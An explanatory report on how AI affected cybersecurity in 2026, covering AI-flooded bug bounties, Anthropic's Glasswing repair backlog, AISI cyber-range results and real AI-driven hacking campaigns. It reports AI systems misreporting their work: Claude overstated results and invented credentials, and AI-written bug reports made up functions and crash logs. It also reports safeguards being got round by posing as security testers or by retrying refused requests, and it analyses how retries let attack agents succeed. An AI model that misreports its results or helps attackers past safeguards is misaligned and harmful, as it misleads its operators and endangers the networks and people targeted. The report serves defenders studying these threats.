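The curl project paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until January 31, 2026, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). AI had made convincing reports almost effortless to write, but the maintainers still had to investigate each one. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzed a report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash and debugging record were made up.

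Stenberg had tried milder remedies first, according to LWN. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

For the reporters, this was a best-shot problem, because a single accepted report earned a cash reward and rejected reports carried almost no penalty. Bans were meant to penalize failure but didn't work because new accounts were free, whereas ending the bounty removed the reward.

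Even then, some of the AI-assisted reports were good. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Good reports became the norm during 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

But the workload did not shrink. Late that month, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026. Each takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg notes that the better ones take longer, though the fix is usually quick. Maintainers can dismiss a report about a made-up function once they have looked for the function, but with a real bug they must work out whether an attacker could ever reach it and gain anything by doing so. Stenberg finds AI still weak at that judgment.

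Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, scans open-source projects that sign up for its OSS Scanner service. On November 5 it sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with inputs to reproduce them and in many cases suggested patches (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). By November 14 the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, November 14, 2026). So nearly all the reports identified real flaws in the code, but only about one in nine identified a security problem. A crash test can easily check whether a flaw exists, but it does little to settle whether the flaw is a security problem.

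The curl project began handling reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public on October 26. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets outsiders help assess reports and write up the flaws. It also lets attackers read about minor flaws before there is a fix. The project accepted that risk because its main maintainers were close to their limit.

AI has also given curl some help with repairs. More people contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year, and Stenberg credits AI for much of the increase. But the maintainers still review every contribution by hand, and they now limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time. When 25 more findings arrived from Anthropic's scanner in early December, the maintainers put them off until after the next release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 5, 2026. They already had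 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with that release and 43 patches to copy into the three older versions they maintain.

### Project Glasswing's repair backlog

Many other projects face the same problem. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the results. The table compares the May figures, preserved by Openwall (2026), with the November figures from Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026).

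| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. It may take less time, since they will decide that some bugs are not worth fixing.

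The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By this count, maintainers had fixed 4% of the flaws reported to them.

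Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is probably the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone but not its numbers. By either count, the great majority of the reported flaws remain open.

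The model's wrong answers explain little of this. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. If Claude had been right every time, the firms would have confirmed only 367 more. Nearly 32,000 candidates had not had this review, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Greater accuracy would speed up the work a lot only if people trusted the model enough to skip the review, and at 94% they can't, because nobody knows in advance which 6% are wrong.

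The 94.2% figure is also generous. It includes flaws that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and the findings were judged by firms that Anthropic engaged, not by the maintainers. Anthropic has since sent maintainers more than 3,000 findings without the outside check, so the maintainers have to verify those themselves.

Anthropic has marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of the company's own findings. Nearly a quarter of the entries were therefore flaws that Claude had already found. Because its results are correlated in this way, additional searching yields less than the raw totals suggest. VulnCheck also points to the duplicates, but takes them as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first, which doesn't match Anthropic's definition.

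Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that confirms every finding before a maintainer sees it. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but the result fits Stenberg's account of how time is spent.

### Which flaws attackers use

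Glasswing accounts for only a small part of a surge in reported software flaws. By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 CVE entries for 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. It could trace 442 of the 2026 entries to Anthropic.

If attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, they are now exploiting about twice as many as in 2025. But if that share is as low as one in a hundred, defenders could leave most flaws for later, provided they knew which ones attackers would choose. AI severity ratings have not helped much with this so far, because they mark too many findings as urgent to show defenders where to start. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated in September that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, among findings that both had rated.

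Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful defensive program would also produce a low number, because it gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. The count is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it does not cover the thousands of flaws whose details are still secret.

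### What Mythos improved

An attacker who finds a flaw also needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorized access or control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, reaches different conclusions about Mythos’ ability to find flaws and its ability to develop exploits.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test a model's ability to build exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Part of the lead came from tests in which the model attacked simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

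The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may simply have searched more. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, which several AI tools had scanned before, Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

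Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. The skill that helps attackers most therefore also makes it easier for defenders to verify flaws. Curl's maintainers spend hours or days trying to establish whether a reported bug matters, and a working exploit shows that it does, while a crashing input shows only that the bug exists. But an attacker with a working exploit has nearly everything needed, while the defender still has to fix the program and get the fix installed.

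### Scanning code before release

Much of the backlog exists because outsiders are finding flaws in software that is already in use. Companies can avoid some of the backlog by scanning their code before they release it. The company's programmers make the repairs, and they know which parts of the program an attacker could reach. If the flaw was introduced in the unreleased code, there are no installed copies to update. If attackers later run the same model on the released program, most of the flaws it could find will already be fixed.

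There are signs that this works. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Firefox 150 shipped in April with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to devtake. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), while open-source maintainers had patched 629 from its reports. The comparison is loose because the companies are describing their own successes and an internal "issue" may be minor. Still, an owner with staff and full control of the code can move faster than a few maintainers working through an outsider's findings.

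Open-source projects often lack the staff to fix flaws, and most modern software contains their code. A company that scans everything it writes can still ship a flaw in an open-source component. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Funding maintainers addresses the staff shortage more directly than another scanner would.

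A clean scan also means only that the current model found no flaws. The curl project uses AI tools to analyze its code and review changes, yet after Mythos Preview found a single flaw there in the spring, Anthropic later found a high-severity vulnerability and others kept finding more flaws. An attacker can search the same release again with next year's model for as long as anyone still runs it. The owner can search it again too, but each new fix then has to reach every installed copy, which is slow even when the danger is known. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's.

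## AI agents attacking the UK AI Security Institute's test networks

A working exploit usually gives an intruder control of one program or one machine. To take over a whole company network, the intruder must also reach other machines, collect passwords, gain wider permissions and get to the systems that manage everyone's accounts. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the attacker has a weakest-link problem. Some of the best measurements of how well AI handles this problem come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models before and after release. AISI runs the models as agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks and defenses. Between April and December 2026, the best result in these tests went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a weakly defended range to 12 in 12 on a hardened one.

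### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route to the end, so every step is possible. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

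Each attempt gets a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI reports the average number of steps completed per attempt and the number of attempts that reach the end.

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18.

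AISI then received a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment), in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Because the steps form a chain, that failure revealed little about whether it could attack the industrial systems that came later.

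Models did much better on single tasks. AISI has a separate set of narrow tests, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in one self-contained system. Six of these tests would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

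### How reliable is each step?

If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent of one another, the chain formula also works backwards. A 30% completion rate then implies that the model gets through each step with probability

*p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%*

and a 60% completion rate implies about 98.4%. On this reading, the completion rate doubled because failures per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. Even the April version was getting nearly every step right, and most of its runs still failed.

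The step counts don't quite fit an equal chance of success at every step, though. If each step had a 96.3% chance and each run ended at its first failure, the average run would complete about 18 steps and the average failed run about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall and 18 in failed runs. With only ten runs, the difference could be luck, but a few hard steps in the second half of the attack would also produce it. In the extreme case, a model could complete 31 steps without fail and the remaining one 30% of the time. It would finish as often as a model with 96.3% reliability throughout, but would need to improve at only one step.

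A bigger problem with the calculation is that agents can retry, for example by reading the error message after a wrong command and entering a different one. The 96.3% is therefore the chance that the agent gets past a step before its budget runs out. If it can make five independent tries at each step, it needs a success rate of only 48% per try, and with ten tries it needs only 28%. A model can therefore finish The Last Ones even if most of its tries fail, because the test is a weakest-link problem made up of 32 best-shot problems.

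This would also explain why the token budget matters so much. Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as its budget grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. Extra tokens allow more tries, which can make each step more reliable without any change to the model.

An attacker on an unwatched network can also repeat the whole chain. With five independent attempts, a model that finishes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and a model that finishes 60% of the time has a 99% chance. The improvement between April and May would matter much more to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

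### Zero Energy

AISI next spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. This time AISI planted no attack route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit one by itself in a network whose designers had thought through the likely threats.

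Zorz (2026) describes the defenses in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company's corporate, management and research systems belong to three separate "forests", Microsoft's term for self-contained directories of accounts and permissions. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine. Computers run protective software and sign or encrypt the messages they send each other.

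The agent began on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the built-in administrator account for the research systems, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI told the agent only this objective and gave it no internet access.

AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. All three models it tested are from OpenAI.

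| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

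GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fitted within the budget for The Last Ones. A bigger budget therefore can't be the main reason it did so much better than the spring models.

A model would need to succeed at each step 99.8% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing a 32-step chain twelve times in a row. Zero Energy has no equivalent figure because it has no planted route, and therefore no fixed list of steps.

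GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, only months before the two models that never failed. Greater reliability alone could explain such a jump. If reliability per step rises from 85% to 99.8%, the chance of completing 32 steps rises from under 1% to 94%. But the older model may instead have met a single obstacle that it could not pass, and AISI's description of the successful runs makes this seem more likely. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, network protocol analysis and operating system internals. AISI had never seen models do this on its ranges. Retries alone would not have been enough, because repeating a known technique does not help when the defenses always stop it.

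Irregular, another evaluator, found a similar difference between the two generations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real products, including widely used software. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

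Zero Energy's designers also had a weakest-link problem, because they had to close every route to the research systems, while the agents had to complete every step of just one route. The designers had expert help and five months, but they still left openings, including an ordinary configuration mistake.

### What the test left out

The mistake was in the range's router, which let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outward-facing computers. The agents still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

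Leaving out the first stage of an attack chain can greatly change the result. If the agents could have broken through the outer defenses only half the time, the 12 successes would have fallen to about six. Nobody knows the true rate, and tests on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower can't be used to estimate it because agents start inside those networks too. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

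The test networks also differed from real ones in other ways that helped the agents. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets that attackers commonly steal to move through a network. The machines also lacked the latest security patches because AISI had set them up with patches from before September 2026.

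The small size of the Zero Energy network could have helped or hindered the agents. It has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have, so the agents had less to search but also fewer ways in. For example, they had no employees to trick into giving up a password, as an intruder at a real company could try to do.

AISI also ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. If a model refuses to carry out a necessary step, the attack stops there, as it would after any other failure. But an attacker may be able to reword the request and try again, so even a safeguard that usually works has to withstand repeated attempts.

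In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Zorz, AISI thinks the agents might have done even better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance. The test also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

### What an active defender would change

Zero Energy's protective software worked automatically, with no human or AI security team to investigate alerts and respond to them. The agent therefore lost only some time and tokens when an attempt failed.

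Retrying is riskier for an attacker when a defender can respond. The agent that makes up to five tries at each step, with a 48% chance of success per try, finishes a 32-step chain 30% of the time. Its successful runs average about 28 failed tries. If each failed try had a 2% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, the agent would finish only about 17% of the time. A more accurate agent would lose less because it would fail fewer tries. An agent that succeeds on the first try can therefore get the same score on an unmonitored test network as one that succeeds on the fifth, even though it would be much more dangerous against a defender.

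Speed would also matter in a defended network, where two models with perfect records on Zero Energy could do very differently. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of finding and removing an intruder, a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish before being stopped 45% of the time, compared with 11% for a run of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median.

This calculation assumes that the chance of getting caught depends on the hours spent inside the network. If it depends instead on the number of suspicious actions, a fast agent that takes the same actions as a slow one is just as likely to set off an alarm, though it may still finish before anyone responds.

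Defenders can also undo an intruder's progress by resetting a stolen password or disconnecting a captured machine, which forces the agent to repeat steps. In Lohn's model of layered defenses, an attacker who had to beat every layer in a single run needed far more tries than one who kept their progress. A real defender would restore some layers and miss others, so the number of tries needed would fall somewhere between the two.

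Some early evidence suggests that live responses work. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when the company's automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. That range is too wide to suggest a typical effect, and the company is promoting its own technology.

AISI said in April that it would build test networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had neither, so its results don't show whether either Astra model could stay hidden in a live network.

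### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, alongside the results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the assessment's main judgments. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today.

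It also expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run that began at 6 p.m. would be over by 9:30 the next morning. A company whose security staff work only office hours might not read the first alert until after the intruder had taken control.

The NCSC's first piece of advice is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. This leaves a defender with fewer exposed systems to secure. If each exposed system has an independent 2% chance of containing a hole an attacker can use, a company with fifty such systems has a 64% chance of at least one hole, compared with 18% for a company with ten.

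For systems that have to stay exposed, the NCSC wants organizations to install patches within hours and watch continuously for signs of a break-in. But Moody's found that organizations typically take three months to patch even flaws already under attack. The NCSC also recommends replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Inside the network, its advice includes strengthening logins, testing backups and rehearsing the response to an attack.

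Most of the urgent advice therefore concerns the outer edge of the network, which Zero Energy's faulty router let the agents skip. The test result still supports that advice, because the chance of a complete takeover is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over from the inside. If the latter is close to 100% when nobody responds, the defender has to keep intruders out or catch them once they are in.

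The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable abilities during 2027, based on AISI reporting that they trail the leading models by four to six months. The forecast is uncertain because AISI cautioned in an earlier comparison that the gap it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, OpenAI's safeguards will offer less protection, because attackers can run an open model themselves and remove its built-in restrictions.

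## AI-run hacking campaigns against real organizations

Attackers already use open-weight models, even though these trail the leading ones. In late summer 2026, one attacker used such a model to break into print servers at 395 organizations within three days. A year earlier, state-backed hackers had used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets they had chosen and got into only a handful. Both campaigns relied on AI that made mistakes, but the mistakes mattered much less in the print-server campaign because the attacker didn't care which organizations were hit.

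### Thirty chosen targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers ran the campaign through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got Claude to cooperate by posing as security staff running authorized tests.

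Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the major steps, such as launching the first real attack, using stolen logins and choosing which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a way in and look around, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

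Testing a made-up password is quick, though the failed login may leave a trace in the target's records. Still, checking Claude's work can't have cancelled out the benefit of using it. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, each hour they spent produced five to ten hours' worth of work. Even if half of what Claude did was worthless, each hour would still have produced between three and about five and a half hours' worth of useful work.

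It's less clear how far Claude's errors explain the small number of successful intrusions, because the targets were probably harder to break into than most and Anthropic cut the campaign short. Anthropic detected the hackers through their sustained activity and banned their accounts over the next ten days as it found them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers has no AI supplier that could detect him this way.

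### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organizations use to manage printers. It published a fix for serious flaws in the software on Thursday, August 27, 2026. The following Monday, an attacker who probably speaks Russian started trying to exploit them, according to GreyNoise, a security company that had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since July. The attacker broke into the first real target less than four hours after setting up a workspace.

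The next morning he launched hundreds of AI agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2 they had entered at least 440 servers in 48 countries. The table shows how far they got.

| Result | Servers | Share of those entered |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 440 | 100% |
| Agents collected login details | 280 | 64% |
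| Agents extracted deeper system secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Agents took full control of the victim's network | 12 | 2.7% |

The last figure probably understates what the agents could have done, because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in. When the agents did take over a network, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. They succeeded where security was weak, for instance where the victim had given the print server administrator privileges or had never installed fixes from 2021. These networks were much less secure than the hardened test network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every run.

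The attacker also hid some of the failures by trying the attack before the main campaign on a small practice network he had built with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. Mistakes there wasted a little time but alerted nobody.

Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut more than whom the attacker wanted to target. Any organization with an unpatched server was a possible target.

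### Ten thousand targets or one

This is the weakest-target situation, in which attackers go after whoever is least protected. If one victim is as good as another, an attacker who fails loses only the resources spent on that attempt.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of breaking into an ordinary organization and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. An attacker uses it once against each of 10,000 organizations, at $2 per attempt. He spends $20,000 and breaks into 100 organizations on average. If the results are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

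Now suppose he wants to break into one particular, well-defended organization. Each try has a 0.2% chance of success and a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. By the earlier formula for attacks that risk exposure, his chance of ever getting in is 0.2/(0.2 + 10), or about 2%. The attack ends after about ten tries on average and costs about $20, so a bigger budget wouldn't help him. The next table shows how much a better agent would help him in each case.

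| Change in the agent | 10,000 ordinary targets | One well-defended target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 victims | 2% chance of success |
| Twice the chance of success per try | 200 victims | 4% chance of success |
| Half the chance of an alarm per try | 100 victims | 4% chance of success |

In the mass attack, greater stealth does not help the attacker as long as each alarm protects only the organization where it goes off, so a clumsy, easily detected agent is good enough.

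If each ordinary victim brings in $5,000, the mass attack earns $500,000 before costs. The attack on the single target would earn as much on average only if that target were worth about $25 million, or some 5,000 times as much as an ordinary victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes the general point that an attacker who has to put effort into each victim reaches far fewer of them, so he needs victims whose value is far above average, and he must be able to identify them. A spy agency may well value one ministry's files that highly, and it has to accept the worse odds because it has no use for easier targets such as a school's print server.

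An attacker will have fewer victims if organizations that notice the attack warn the others. If the first to notice could instantly protect all the rest, an attacker working through the list one target at a time would average only 0.2 victims before he had to stop. But if his agents get through 1,000 targets an hour and the warning takes six hours to have any effect, he will have about 60 victims by then. The main PaperCut campaign lasted about 31 hours from launch to the last break-in, so a warning that reached everyone within a day would have come too late for many of the victims.

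Shared defenses can work faster than warnings. GreyNoise found at least one case in which a filter run by Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, stopped the PaperCut attack. Such a company can use one discovery to protect all its customers.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Badly protected organizations have always far outnumbered the successful attacks on them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that an attacker who goes after everybody faces a sum-of-efforts defense, because he has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth.

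AI lowers that cost. In the example, each victim is worth $5,000 and the agent succeeds 1% of the time, so an average try brings in $50. If each try took $200 worth of a skilled person's time, the attacker would lose $1.5 million on the 10,000 targets. At $2 a try, he makes $480,000 from the same targets, though they are no weaker than before.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that this will end the safety of "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Neglecting security made some sense while skilled attackers were scarce, because those attackers were unlikely to target them. These organizations also tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted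 two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

Even the 32% would have been too slow for PaperCut, because the agents launched their main attack on the fifth day after the fix came out. If organizations install a fix at random times over two weeks, 64% of them are still vulnerable on day five. This helps justify the NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours. But fast patching can't prevent every attack. In 2025, about 29% of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited came under attack on or before the day of publication, according to VulnCheck figures that GreyNoise cites.

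Some attackers don't need a software flaw. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with modest skills who got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step. The attackers used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. They failed at almost anything beyond the simplest methods, and when they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

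On November 24, the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers pair software built for red teams (who test systems with the owner's permission) with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents then attack, in quick succession, everything a target has connected to the internet. The results have ranged from outages to full break-ins.

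None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency credits the agents with speed, low cost and exhaustive searches. An attacker that can try every target doesn't need to stop at the weakest, so an organization has less reason to hope that somebody else will be the easier victim. The PaperCut agents, for example, didn't leave a server alone just because the one next to it was easier to attack.

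When attackers are trying everyone, an organization that installs the fix reduces the total number of victims by one instead of diverting the attackers to another target.

### What errors cost the attackers

The best example of an AI mistake that hurt its owner is a case investigated in 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker in China gave orders to a DeepSeek-based agent through a messaging app. In response to one order, the agent set up a file server in the wrong folder, which put the attacker's entire workspace on the open internet. Unit 42 could read the target lists, access keys and the agent's own records of its attacks. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, deleting files after use and turning off some logging.

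The group that attacked the FortiGate devices also left its plans and its victims' data where anyone could read them. AWS blames this on the attackers' carelessness, so it isn't evidence about AI errors. Published cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are on average, because investigators learn most about the attackers who expose themselves.

Exposure can also come too late to prevent a break-in. GreyNoise saw the PaperCut campaign in great detail, but the agents had already broken in. It could still help warn the victims before the attacker, or someone who bought the access from him, used it for theft or extortion. That may have cost him much of the profit, though GreyNoise doesn't know what he planned to do next.

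The same Unit 42 investigation provides the best evidence of wasted effort. The agent's recorded attempts to break in by itself all failed, while the attacker, working manually, took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. This comparison is weaker evidence against the agent than it appears, because the agent tried different flaws from the ones the attacker exploited by hand. Its attempts failed because the targets required a login or lacked a setting the attack depended on.

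The agent may also have stopped too soon. It had a list of 25,209 systems in China that ran one popular program, sampled about 100 of them and found none that it could enter. If the sample was representative, that result is still compatible with up to about 3% of the list, or around 750 systems, being vulnerable. Unit 42 thinks the attacker let the agent narrow its search to save computing power. In a mass attack, narrowing the search can hurt the attacker more than failed attempts do, because it can leave vulnerable systems untried.

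The PaperCut attacker lost some control over whom he hit. He had a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but in GreyNoise's figures, 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries. Nine of the 20 were in South Africa, including one belonging to one of the 12 victims whose networks the agents took over completely. China and Kazakhstan had one each.

GreyNoise calls this a good example of "Agents Gone Wild" but says the cause is uncertain. The agents may have ignored an instruction. However, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, Blackpoint Cyber's investigation of the same campaign, found that the attacker's code also filtered targets by country, using a downloaded database that matches internet addresses to countries. Such databases put some addresses in the wrong country, which could also explain the figures.

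A criminal may tolerate a 5% error of this kind. Still, criminals often spare certain countries so that the police there will leave them alone, and one victim in Kazakhstan might bring unwelcome attention. A government would have more to lose, since a stray attack on an ally or a hospital could cause a diplomatic crisis. So the risk of losing control probably deters governments much more than criminals who break into schools.

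The other weakness that the NCSC sees in today's agents is that they make so many attempts in such a short time that defenders can easily detect them. The agency warns that this may change if future tools are built for stealth, but few attackers seem to have felt they needed stealth so far. According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that even when an older open model refuses a request, attackers can simply start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a way in.

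Some defenders may have nobody available to respond to an attack. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported on December 1 that some firms could no longer take on every client who wanted help and blamed AI for the rise in attacks. Others in the industry disagreed.

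## The same AI agents on attack and on defense

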